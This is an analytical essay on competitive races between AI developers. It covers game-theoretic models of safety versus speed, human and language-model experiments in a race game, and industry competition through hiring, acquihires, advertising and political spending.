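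A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a larger μ makes ability matter more relative to skipping precautions. Complete safety lowers a team's score by one point, so when μ is 10, skipping precautions will rarely change who wins.

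Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader has 0.8 and the runner-up 0.5. The gap between them, Δ, is 0.3. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ, so it would succeed with a probability of at most s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e) × s. The leader can therefore raise its safety until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

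s = Δ/e

or at complete safety if the gap is larger than e. With e = 1, the leader can afford a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With e = 0.5, it can afford 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent.

The more capable team wins either way. The runner-up never builds anything, but its presence makes the leader's AI more dangerous. On average the gap between the top two teams is μ/(n + 1), so as long as μ is no larger than e, the overall chance of disaster is

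1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. A company could be in the second position if it knows exactly how many chips and researchers it has but not how hard the problem is.

If a team that knows no team's capability, including its own, cuts its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, where the cut only adds a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), which is the level the team chooses. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1). In both cases, s cannot exceed 1.

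The table gives the chance of disaster that follows from these formulas.

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

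Going from two teams to five raises the risk everywhere in the table. But it can lower the risk when ability matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats four others.

More surprisingly, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. If a team can't tell whether the race is close, cutting corners has only a small chance of deciding the outcome, but it adds risk whenever that team wins. Once the teams know they are close, the leader has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. Whether it is worse for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on enmity and on μ.

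### The prisoner's dilemma

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses once and can't react to what the others do. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, and in each round a developer works safely or unsafely. Unsafe work is v times as fast and saves the cost of precautions, but a developer that always works unsafely loses everything with probability p. Developers share a small benefit in each round, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

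The payoffs are easiest to see in a short race, where the prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) gives them as averages per round. The payoffs below count only the prize, with v = 1.5 and p = 60 percent. A developer who works safely and wins the whole prize would earn 1.

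| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. As a result, both end up with 0.30, when each could have had 0.50 if both had been safe. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

The race has this structure only at certain levels of risk. Two unsafe developers do worse than two safe ones when p is above 1 − 1/v, or 33 percent in this example. Above 1 − 1/(2v), or 67 percent, each developer does better by being safe if it can be sure that the other will be too. Game theorists call this a coordination problem, and it is easier to solve because the developers need reassurance about each other but no penalties.

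Han and colleagues simulated a population of developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well. They found that safe behavior prevails only when the risk of disaster from unsafe work is above 1 − 1/(3v), where v is how many times faster unsafe developers work. That threshold is 78 percent when v is 1.5. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers end up working unsafely although they would all be better off working safely. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, objects to calling the real race a prisoner's dilemma. That objection can be right even if racing is harmful, since harm can also come from developers failing to coordinate.

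Han and colleagues get a different result for long races, in which the final prize is so distant that the benefits of each round matter more. Safe developers then tend to displace risky ones, and the researchers argue that when the level of risk is low, society should encourage developers to take more chances. But they measure social welfare by the average benefit to developers, so their advice doesn't apply to a technology whose accidents could hurt people outside the race.

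Cimpeanu and colleagues found less unsafe behavior when a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. The largest AI developers all compete with one another, so the original model, in which any developer can compete with any other, fits them better.

### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

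They also find that once there are enough companies, each company keeps racing even though it expects to lose by it. A hypothetical example shows how this can be rational. Suppose a catastrophe would cost a company 100, and its rivals have a 20 percent chance of causing one. If the company stays out, it expects to lose 20. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22 percent, but it gets a one-in-four chance at a prize of 30, which it collects only if there is no catastrophe. It now expects to lose about 16. It would prefer that nobody raced, but it is better off joining if the others are racing. In a summary of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the paper's authors teach, Dziuda says that such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

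This could explain why some executives warn about catastrophe while spending heavily on the technology, and why they might sincerely want rules that bind everyone. It is also a convenient explanation for an executive who would have raced anyway. A company's statements can't show whether its executives are sincere, because under this model a reluctant racer would give the same warnings and spend as heavily as a cynical one.

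In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few companies, it can also make them safer, because they can invest in precautions as well as speed. A limit on computing power could therefore make development less safe in a concentrated market. The high cost of frontier models looks like an advantage in this model because it has kept most newcomers out. But the argument for having fewer developers also serves the existing ones' interests, and the model covers the risk of disaster but not the danger of leaving so much power with two or three companies.

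### Three reasons to hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes three reasons for a developer to go fast. The developer prefers to earn its money sooner (discounting). It bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' businesses too (shared hazard). Arriving early also improves its chance of becoming the market leader (the contest).

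Gan's model covers the "takeoff period," between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay lowers the risk because safety research continues in the meantime. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle. (The total hazard H is the danger added up over the period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) For N developers, the hurdle is

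N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the fraction of the industry's value that goes to the winner as a prize. Gan uses three developers, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Discounting then adds 0.25 percentage points to the hurdle, shared hazard adds 0.5 and the contest adds 7.5.

| Situation | Hurdle per month | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
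|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without shared hazard | 2.75% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, about 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule closes. If Gan removes shared hazard first, the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap, because the two forces multiply each other. The average of these figures is 65 percent if racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, but the average falls to 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent.

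Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set κ, the strength of the contest, so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model can't be evidence that the contest is strong. Under the common rule, developers would also use just 0.06 percent of their computing power to make models more capable. No industry would accept that, and the share is so low partly because the model leaves out revenue during the takeoff and any benefit to customers from better AI. Slowing down would also only prolong the danger if safety researchers learned nothing in the extra months.

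The comparisons between policies are more useful. If every developer has to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. It would fall further, but the developers respond by racing faster. Gan expects the same weakness in the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

If every developer published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by their common rule. In practice, developers publish late and withhold some research, and what they do publish also helps foreign competitors.

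The models differ on how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down too if they believe the company's commitment. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize relative to what every survivor receives. With the numbers above, a small slowdown by one developer has no effect on the others, and a large one makes them slow down only partly. The case for slowing down to set an example therefore depends on facts about the market that nobody has measured.

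### When rivals can see and respond

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote them and ask why two companies with that preference might still fail to stop.

In the model, two companies each keep developing AI until they decide to stop for good. Further development risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits, but a company that has stopped keeps earning from what it has built. At some point the risk becomes too great to justify continuing, even for a company whose rival has already stopped. If each company can immediately see what the other does, neither goes beyond this point, because each knows that if it stops, its rival will notice and it will be in the rival's interest to stop too.

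That reasoning fails if companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops alone gives up its position while its rival carries on, and stopping may have achieved very little by the time the rival notices. Both may then race until there is a disaster, even though each is acting sensibly given what it expects of the other.

Better monitoring doesn't always help, however. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that suspect their rival might keep racing whatever happens. When trust is very low, they always race. When trust is moderate, faster monitoring can at first make things worse, because a company that will soon know whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. With even faster monitoring, stopping becomes sustainable again.

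In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can speed up and slow down as they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where 1 is the fastest a company can develop AI. There is no danger as long as the best AI stays within what safety research can handle, but beyond that there is a growing or constant risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The companies can race at full speed or keep level with safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

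The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. They summarize the danger as a single number, the effective hazard.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes | Range if g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing | Below 0.5 |
| In between | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing | Above 1 |

An outcome is stable here if neither company gains by changing its behavior alone. When the danger is moderate, both racing and restraint can be stable, so what the companies do depends on what they expect of each other. Greater danger makes restraint easier, because the companies would lose their own profits in a disaster. But because they consider only those profits, they may not slow down for a risk that is far too large for everyone else.

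The second paper also helps explain why secrecy matters. With a constant hazard of 0.9, a discount rate of 3 and the other numbers as in the table, each company's future is worth 0.40 in the model's units if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A company that raced while its rival kept pacing forever would get 0.417.

A company gains by cheating only if its rival takes long enough to notice. If the rival notices at once, it starts racing too, and the cheater ends up with 0.345 instead of 0.40. A company that can hide a better model until release builds a lead before the rival can respond. With these numbers, pacing is stable only if the rival notices within about 0.6 units of time. In that time, a racing company's progress would more than triple its own profit if its rival stood still.

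These units are made up, so we can't use them to work out how many months of secrecy would be too many. But real delays can be long. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside safety assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal models. A shorter delay would make pacing possible in more cases but wouldn't guarantee it, because in their model of secret development, racing by both companies remains a stable outcome however short the delay is.

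This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know more about each other, but the races differ in what a developer can do with the information. If the race is decided by one choice, a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own precautions. In a race that continues, it can also hold back on the condition that its rival does too. Each team then has a reason to slow down, because the other will see it and respond.

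Real developers are in both situations at once. A company can learn from a published benchmark score that a rival is close, but not much about whether the rival is skipping tests. Regular reports on how fast each company is developing its internal models would be more useful for keeping an agreement. But even these reports could encourage racing if there were no agreement, or if the companies thought the decisive moment was too near to leave time to respond.

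### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race of this kind. They recruited participants online and analyzed the choices of 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person played a company developing a technology and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. The game had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so the average game lasted nine rounds.

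Choosing Safe moved a player one step forward, and choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the other player chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the other player chose Unsafe. The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 points, or the players won 50 each if they tied. But a winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

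Two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each over nine rounds. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 points in the 10 percent group, 27 in the 60 percent group and 7 in the 90 percent group. People still chose Unsafe often in all three groups.

The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people who showed a liking for risk in a separate test were not noticeably more likely to choose Unsafe.

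The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players responded to their opponents' choices. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

There is weaker evidence that falling behind, which gave the paper its title, led players to take more risk. After a round in which both had played Safe, each step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis accounted for the player's first choice, and not significant (p = 0.113) when it didn't. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, being ahead made them, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

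The rules may also explain part of the effect. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. A player who was far behind was unlikely to do either, so choosing Unsafe paid more at almost no risk. The researchers interpret the pattern as fear of falling behind, but a player who understood the rules would have done much the same without that fear.

The experiment suggests that unsafe choices can spread from one player to the other, as one would expect from the models with repeated choices. It does not show that competition makes people less careful, because everyone in it had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group that played alone.

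### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play against copies of themselves under the same rules. They compared 60 records of play per model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 22 and 33 percent of the time, respectively.

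GPT-5.4-nano's average of 54 percent was close to the human rate, but the model didn't respond to the race as people did. The researchers sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, while GPT-5-nano followed just three mostly safe patterns in 95 percent of its games.

Position in the race had no consistent effect either. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the researchers gave it the personality of a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe less often in last place (50 percent) than in the lead (63 percent).

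It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this thoroughly only for another model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the game's next state correctly only 22 percent of the time. Describing the same game with a different story changed how often it chose Unsafe by as much as 34 percentage points. These results are a reason to be wary of using language models as stand-ins for people in such experiments, and they are very weak evidence of how the companies that make the models would behave.

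### If there is no single winner

In the AI market so far, second place has been worth a great deal. Anthropic erased much of OpenAI's early lead, and developers that follow a few months behind still find customers. A developer therefore has less to gain by taking a serious risk to be first than it would in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where one team wins the whole prize.

RAND, an American research institute, discusses the view that the leading AGI developer could pull ahead permanently. A company that expects this will race for that lead even if a permanent lead isn't possible.

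Developers could also make losing less costly by agreeing to share the gains. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such an agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each company pledges a fraction τ of its profits from winning to good causes, which the others also value to some extent. The agreement has the same effect on safety as multiplying enmity by

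(1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where d measures how little the companies care about the causes, from 0 (as much as their own profit) to 1 (not at all). In the earlier example with a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, a pledge of half the profits with d = 0.2 would let the leader raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.54. The chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 46 percent. If the companies cared nothing for the causes, the pledge would make no difference to safety.

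Bova and colleagues show that companies would often gain by joining if everyone else did too. They acknowledge the harder problem, which is that a company might not keep its word after winning a race for such a powerful technology.

### Who suffers from a disaster

The models also differ in who bears the loss from an accident. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster ruins every team. Han and colleagues assume in their main version that only the unsafe developer loses its gains, which should make it more careful than a developer that shares the damage with others. They found that spreading the loss among the developers didn't change their main results.

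Many accidents would mostly hurt people outside the industry. If a model helps a criminal or gives dangerous medical advice, its developer may lose some customers, but the victims bear most of the harm. Unless the law or their customers penalize them for that harm, developers have less reason to be careful than they would in any theoretical model where an accident makes them lose everything.

Developers have a strong selfish reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them along with everyone else. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company may race anyway if it expects others to create the danger whether or not it takes part. Fudenberg and Koh get a more hopeful result because in their models a company can expect its restraint to affect what its rival does. That assumption accounts for much of the difference between pessimistic and optimistic models.

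### When safety pays

In every model described here, precautions slow developers down or use up resources. But in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield pointed out that companies also have selfish reasons to invest in safety. Customers may avoid unsafe products, accidents damage a company's reputation, and courts can make it pay for the harm it causes. Askell and her co-authors still thought competition could lead companies to invest too little, but they believed companies could sometimes solve this problem by cooperating, especially when they trust one another and lose little if a partner cheats.

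A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much such rewards might matter. Suppose customers value safety enough that the first 0.3 of it doesn't set a team back in the race. In the example with a gap of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader can then choose a safety level of 0.6 instead of 0.3, and the chance of disaster drops from 70 to 40 percent. The race still discourages any precaution beyond that.

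Some safety work improves the product. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants one that follows instructions and doesn't delete files, so a developer can gain customers by making its models more reliable. Customers can notice that kind of safety after a while, but they can't easily tell whether a developer spent an extra month checking for a rare and catastrophic failure. Even if they know, they may not pay for the extra checking, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

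Liability has a similar limit. The threat of a lawsuit gives a company good reason to prevent harm that it could be made to pay for, but much less reason to prevent harm so large that the company couldn't pay or no court would survive to hear the case. Customers, reputation and the courts are therefore likely to work better against ordinary failures than against the disasters that most of these models are about.

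## Competing for researchers, customers and political influence

A developer can strengthen itself and weaken a competitor by hiring the people who built the competitor's AI systems. Meta tried this on a large scale in the summer of 2025. The theoretical models leave out this option and assume that each developer has to build its own capability.

### Meta's recruitment drive

After Meta's Llama 4 disappointed that spring, the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google and Apple. In June Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By comparison, the median chief executive of a large American company earned $17.1 million in 2024 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

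Altman seems to have been right about the size of Meta's offers but wrong about their structure. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta's Andrew Bosworth told employees that $100 million was the total pay for some new hires, not a signing bonus. The Decoder (2025) reported that Wired's sources described packages of up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and said at least ten had gone to OpenAI employees. According to Fortune (2025), Ruoming Pang, who left Apple, reportedly got $200 million over several years. Nearly all these figures come from unnamed sources or from a competitor, so the exact amounts are uncertain.

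Altman had also said that the offers weren't working. Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort*, found the claim at least partly wrong, because Meta had hired four leading researchers from OpenAI by early July.

Meta spent far more to hire a few executives. It invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, to bring over its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and members of his team. It also agreed to buy Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman's venture capital firm before hiring both men. Gross had been running Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever started after leaving OpenAI.

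These sums are easier to understand given the cost of compute. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $39.5 billion a year on compute. A researcher who found a way to do the same work with 1 percent less compute would save $395 million in a year, more than the largest reported pay package costs over four years. Few researchers will do that, and an employer can't know in advance which ones will. But a company already spending tens of billions on chips may reasonably prefer overpaying ten people to using the chips badly.

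It is hard to say whether the hiring worked for Meta. Muse Spark, the model it released the following April, came close to the frontier but did not reach it. Meta had also bought a lot of computing power in the meantime, so the new researchers were not the only reason for the model's performance.

### Hiring the leaders and licensing the technology

A developer that wants a start-up's whole research team can buy the start-up, but since 2024 large technology companies have often hired its leaders and paid to license its technology instead. Lawyers call this a reverse acquihire. Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI was an early example.

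Google's deal with Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, shows how a developer can hire a start-up's leaders and license its technology without buying the company. OpenAI had offered about $3 billion for Windsurf in 2025. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* reports that the purchase fell through partly because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. On July 11 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers. Google agreed to pay $2.4 billion in compensation and license fees but took no shares, VentureBeat reported. Windsurf still owned its technology and, because the license was nonexclusive, could sell it to others. Three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company, including its product and customers.

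Google avoided a merger review this way. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the American antitrust agencies before most large acquisitions and wait while the agencies examine them. Torys (2026) puts the usual threshold at $133.9 million, about an eighteenth of what Google paid. The requirement applies only to a company that buys voting shares or assets, as the American Action Forum explains, so it doesn't cover hiring people. Avoiding a long review is a large advantage when competitors are a few months apart.

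These deals mainly hurt the employees who stay behind. People often join a start-up for low pay and shares, expecting to make their money when someone buys the company. Google's deal left most of Windsurf's 250 employees unsure of their future, and those who had joined within the previous year reportedly got nothing, according to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. Cognition then acquired Windsurf and gave all the remaining employees a financial stake. Employees at other start-ups can't count on a second buyer, so deals like Google's make shares a weaker reason to join a start-up.

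In January 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said the agency would investigate acquihire deals (WilmerHale, *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry*, 2026). Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026), three Democratic senators, urged him to proceed. They cited Windsurf and a newer deal in which Nvidia licensed the technology of Groq, a chip company unrelated to Musk's Grok, and hired its chief executive. In June Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the FTC had become better at spotting these deals before they closed, but he was still studying whether the law gave him adequate tools. The main antitrust statute refers to buying "stock" or "assets," so the FTC might have to persuade a court that a team of researchers with a license counts as one or the other.

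Developers also hire people whose work has suddenly become popular. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, the founder of OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. Altman said OpenClaw would continue as a non-profit foundation with OpenAI's support, according to Cravath (2026).

### Keeping researchers

Companies usually try to keep employees by granting them shares that vest, or become their property, over several years. Anyone who leaves early loses the unvested shares, and a rising share price makes that loss larger. Meta's offers compensated recruits for this loss with shares that vested immediately, but this also gave them less reason to stay at Meta. In *Meta’s $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*, Nolan (2025) described leading AI companies responding with very large retention bonuses and non-compete agreements.

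A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a rival for a set period after leaving. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, voids nearly all of them. Britain allows them if they are reasonable, and British employers can also keep someone on a long paid notice period, known as garden leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that London-based Google DeepMind was keeping some departing British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. The best open-weight model is about three months behind the leaders, so after a year away, a researcher's confidential knowledge is fairly old by the field's standards.

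Some researchers stay for reasons other than pay. One OpenAI employee told Wired that Meta's offer was about enough to get them to move, but others doubted they would have as much influence at Meta.

In California, a company that loses staff to a competitor can still sue over trade secrets. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that former employees had taken confidential information, including Grok source code, to their new jobs. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 and permanently dismissed a second version in June. She said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to take secrets, or that Li disclosed any in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI has appealed.

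Lin reasoned that xAI had to allege convincingly that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. The decision leaves open whether anyone took it. A company that has lost an engineer can often find out which files the engineer copied, but finding out whether the competitor obtained or used them is much harder. xAI never reached a trial, which might have shown this.

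### What researchers take with them

When researchers change employers, the most valuable thing they bring is often knowledge of which experiments failed. This can save the new employer the cost of repeating them, even if the researcher copies no files.

Researchers who change employers also bring cautious practices with them. Amodei's group took its ideas about safety from OpenAI to Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, went to Anthropic in 2024 and continued similar work there. Methods for testing models can spread this way, as training techniques do. A developer with a good reputation for safety may also find it easier to recruit people who care about it.

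But safety practices may spread less easily than training tricks. The new employer will use a training trick because it is profitable, but a safety practice that delays a release needs someone with the authority to insist on it, which a recruit may not have. The old employer keeps the written procedures but loses a person who would have objected when managers wanted to skip them. If the most worried researchers all gather at one company, that company probably becomes more careful and the others less so. This may well be worse overall when any one developer could cause the danger.

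Staff moving between developers might also help them hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier when each developer quickly learns what the other is doing. Staff who change jobs and talk to former colleagues make it harder to keep a model secret for long. This monitoring is very unreliable, and nobody seems to have measured how much it reveals.

### The Super Bowl advertisements

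OpenAI and Anthropic used to compete for customers without saying much about each other. The nearest exception was in May 2025, when Anthropic's billboards in San Francisco called the company "The one without all the drama." Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, dates the change in tone to February 2026.

OpenAI announced in January that it would put advertisements in ChatGPT. Anthropic responded with commercials during the Super Bowl, the most-watched broadcast in the United States, using the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a young man asks a muscular trainer for help getting fit. The trainer answers like a chatbot, then abruptly recommends a brand of insoles and offers a discount code.

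Altman replied before the game in a 420-word post, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints. He said the spots were funny but dishonest, because OpenAI's rules forbade what they showed. He added that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" and that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude. He also said Anthropic wanted to control what people did with AI, partly by blocking companies it disliked from its coding product, and he warned against "one authoritarian company."

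Altman was right on the narrow point. OpenAI had promised to label advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and leave them out of conversations about health or politics. The trainer's sales pitch broke all of these promises except perhaps the last. Daniela Amodei said on television that the commercial wasn't about OpenAI, which is hard to believe.

Anthropic made a better argument in *Claude is a space to think*. It also objected to clearly separated advertisements, because they reward a company for keeping people in conversation longer, when the most helpful answer may be a short one. It added that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on the revenue. Both worries are reasonable, but Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers, so it gave up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would have. It also reserved the right to change its mind as long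 as it explained why.

The campaign also shows that trustworthiness is easier to advertise when customers can check it themselves. Anyone can see whether Claude shows advertisements, but a thirty-second commercial about tests for dangerous abilities would be hard to make, and its claims would be even harder for viewers to check.

### Political money on both sides

Most of the political money went through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other in the 2026 midterms.

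Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors.

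The Public First network wants stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million in February and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the non-profit at the center of the network. Anthropic (2026) says the group can't use the money to influence any candidate's election. That restriction has less effect than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for educational work and spend more of its other donations on candidates. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only a quarter of that had come from Anthropic. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

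The two networks opposed each other most directly in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models. The networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Public First, which supported Bores, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future a friendlier candidate.

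The table gives the results of that race and several others. The figures for New York and South Carolina come from Stan, and the rest come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
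| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost in November |
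| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

White's total for South Carolina is lower, at just under $4.1 million. Altogether, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats in Congress.

By late October, only 5 percent of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Sledge's sources thought the groups had realized how unpopular AI and its data centers were. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Even Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

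The election results are poor evidence of what the money achieved. Most Republicans that either side backed in close races lost, but Democrats did well generally that year. Public First did better in Colorado, but it was attacking a Republican there, so it also benefited from the swing to Democrats. Both networks also spent on safe seats, where a donation can earn a lawmaker's goodwill without changing the result.

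### How unusual this is

Large technology companies have long behaved in much the same way. Waymo, Google's self-driving car company, sued Uber over files an engineer took with him and settled in 2018 for about $245 million in Uber shares. In 2012 and 2013, Microsoft ran a campaign mocking Google for showing advertisements based on people's email. Anthropic accused OpenAI of planning something similar. AI developers couldn't easily agree to stop recruiting from one another. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies end agreements not to approach one another's staff, because such agreements keep pay down.

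The scale of researchers' pay is new, as is the scale of hire-and-license deals, which now involve companies worth billions. With these deals, though, the AI industry may have found a gap in the law that other industries will also use until regulators close it.

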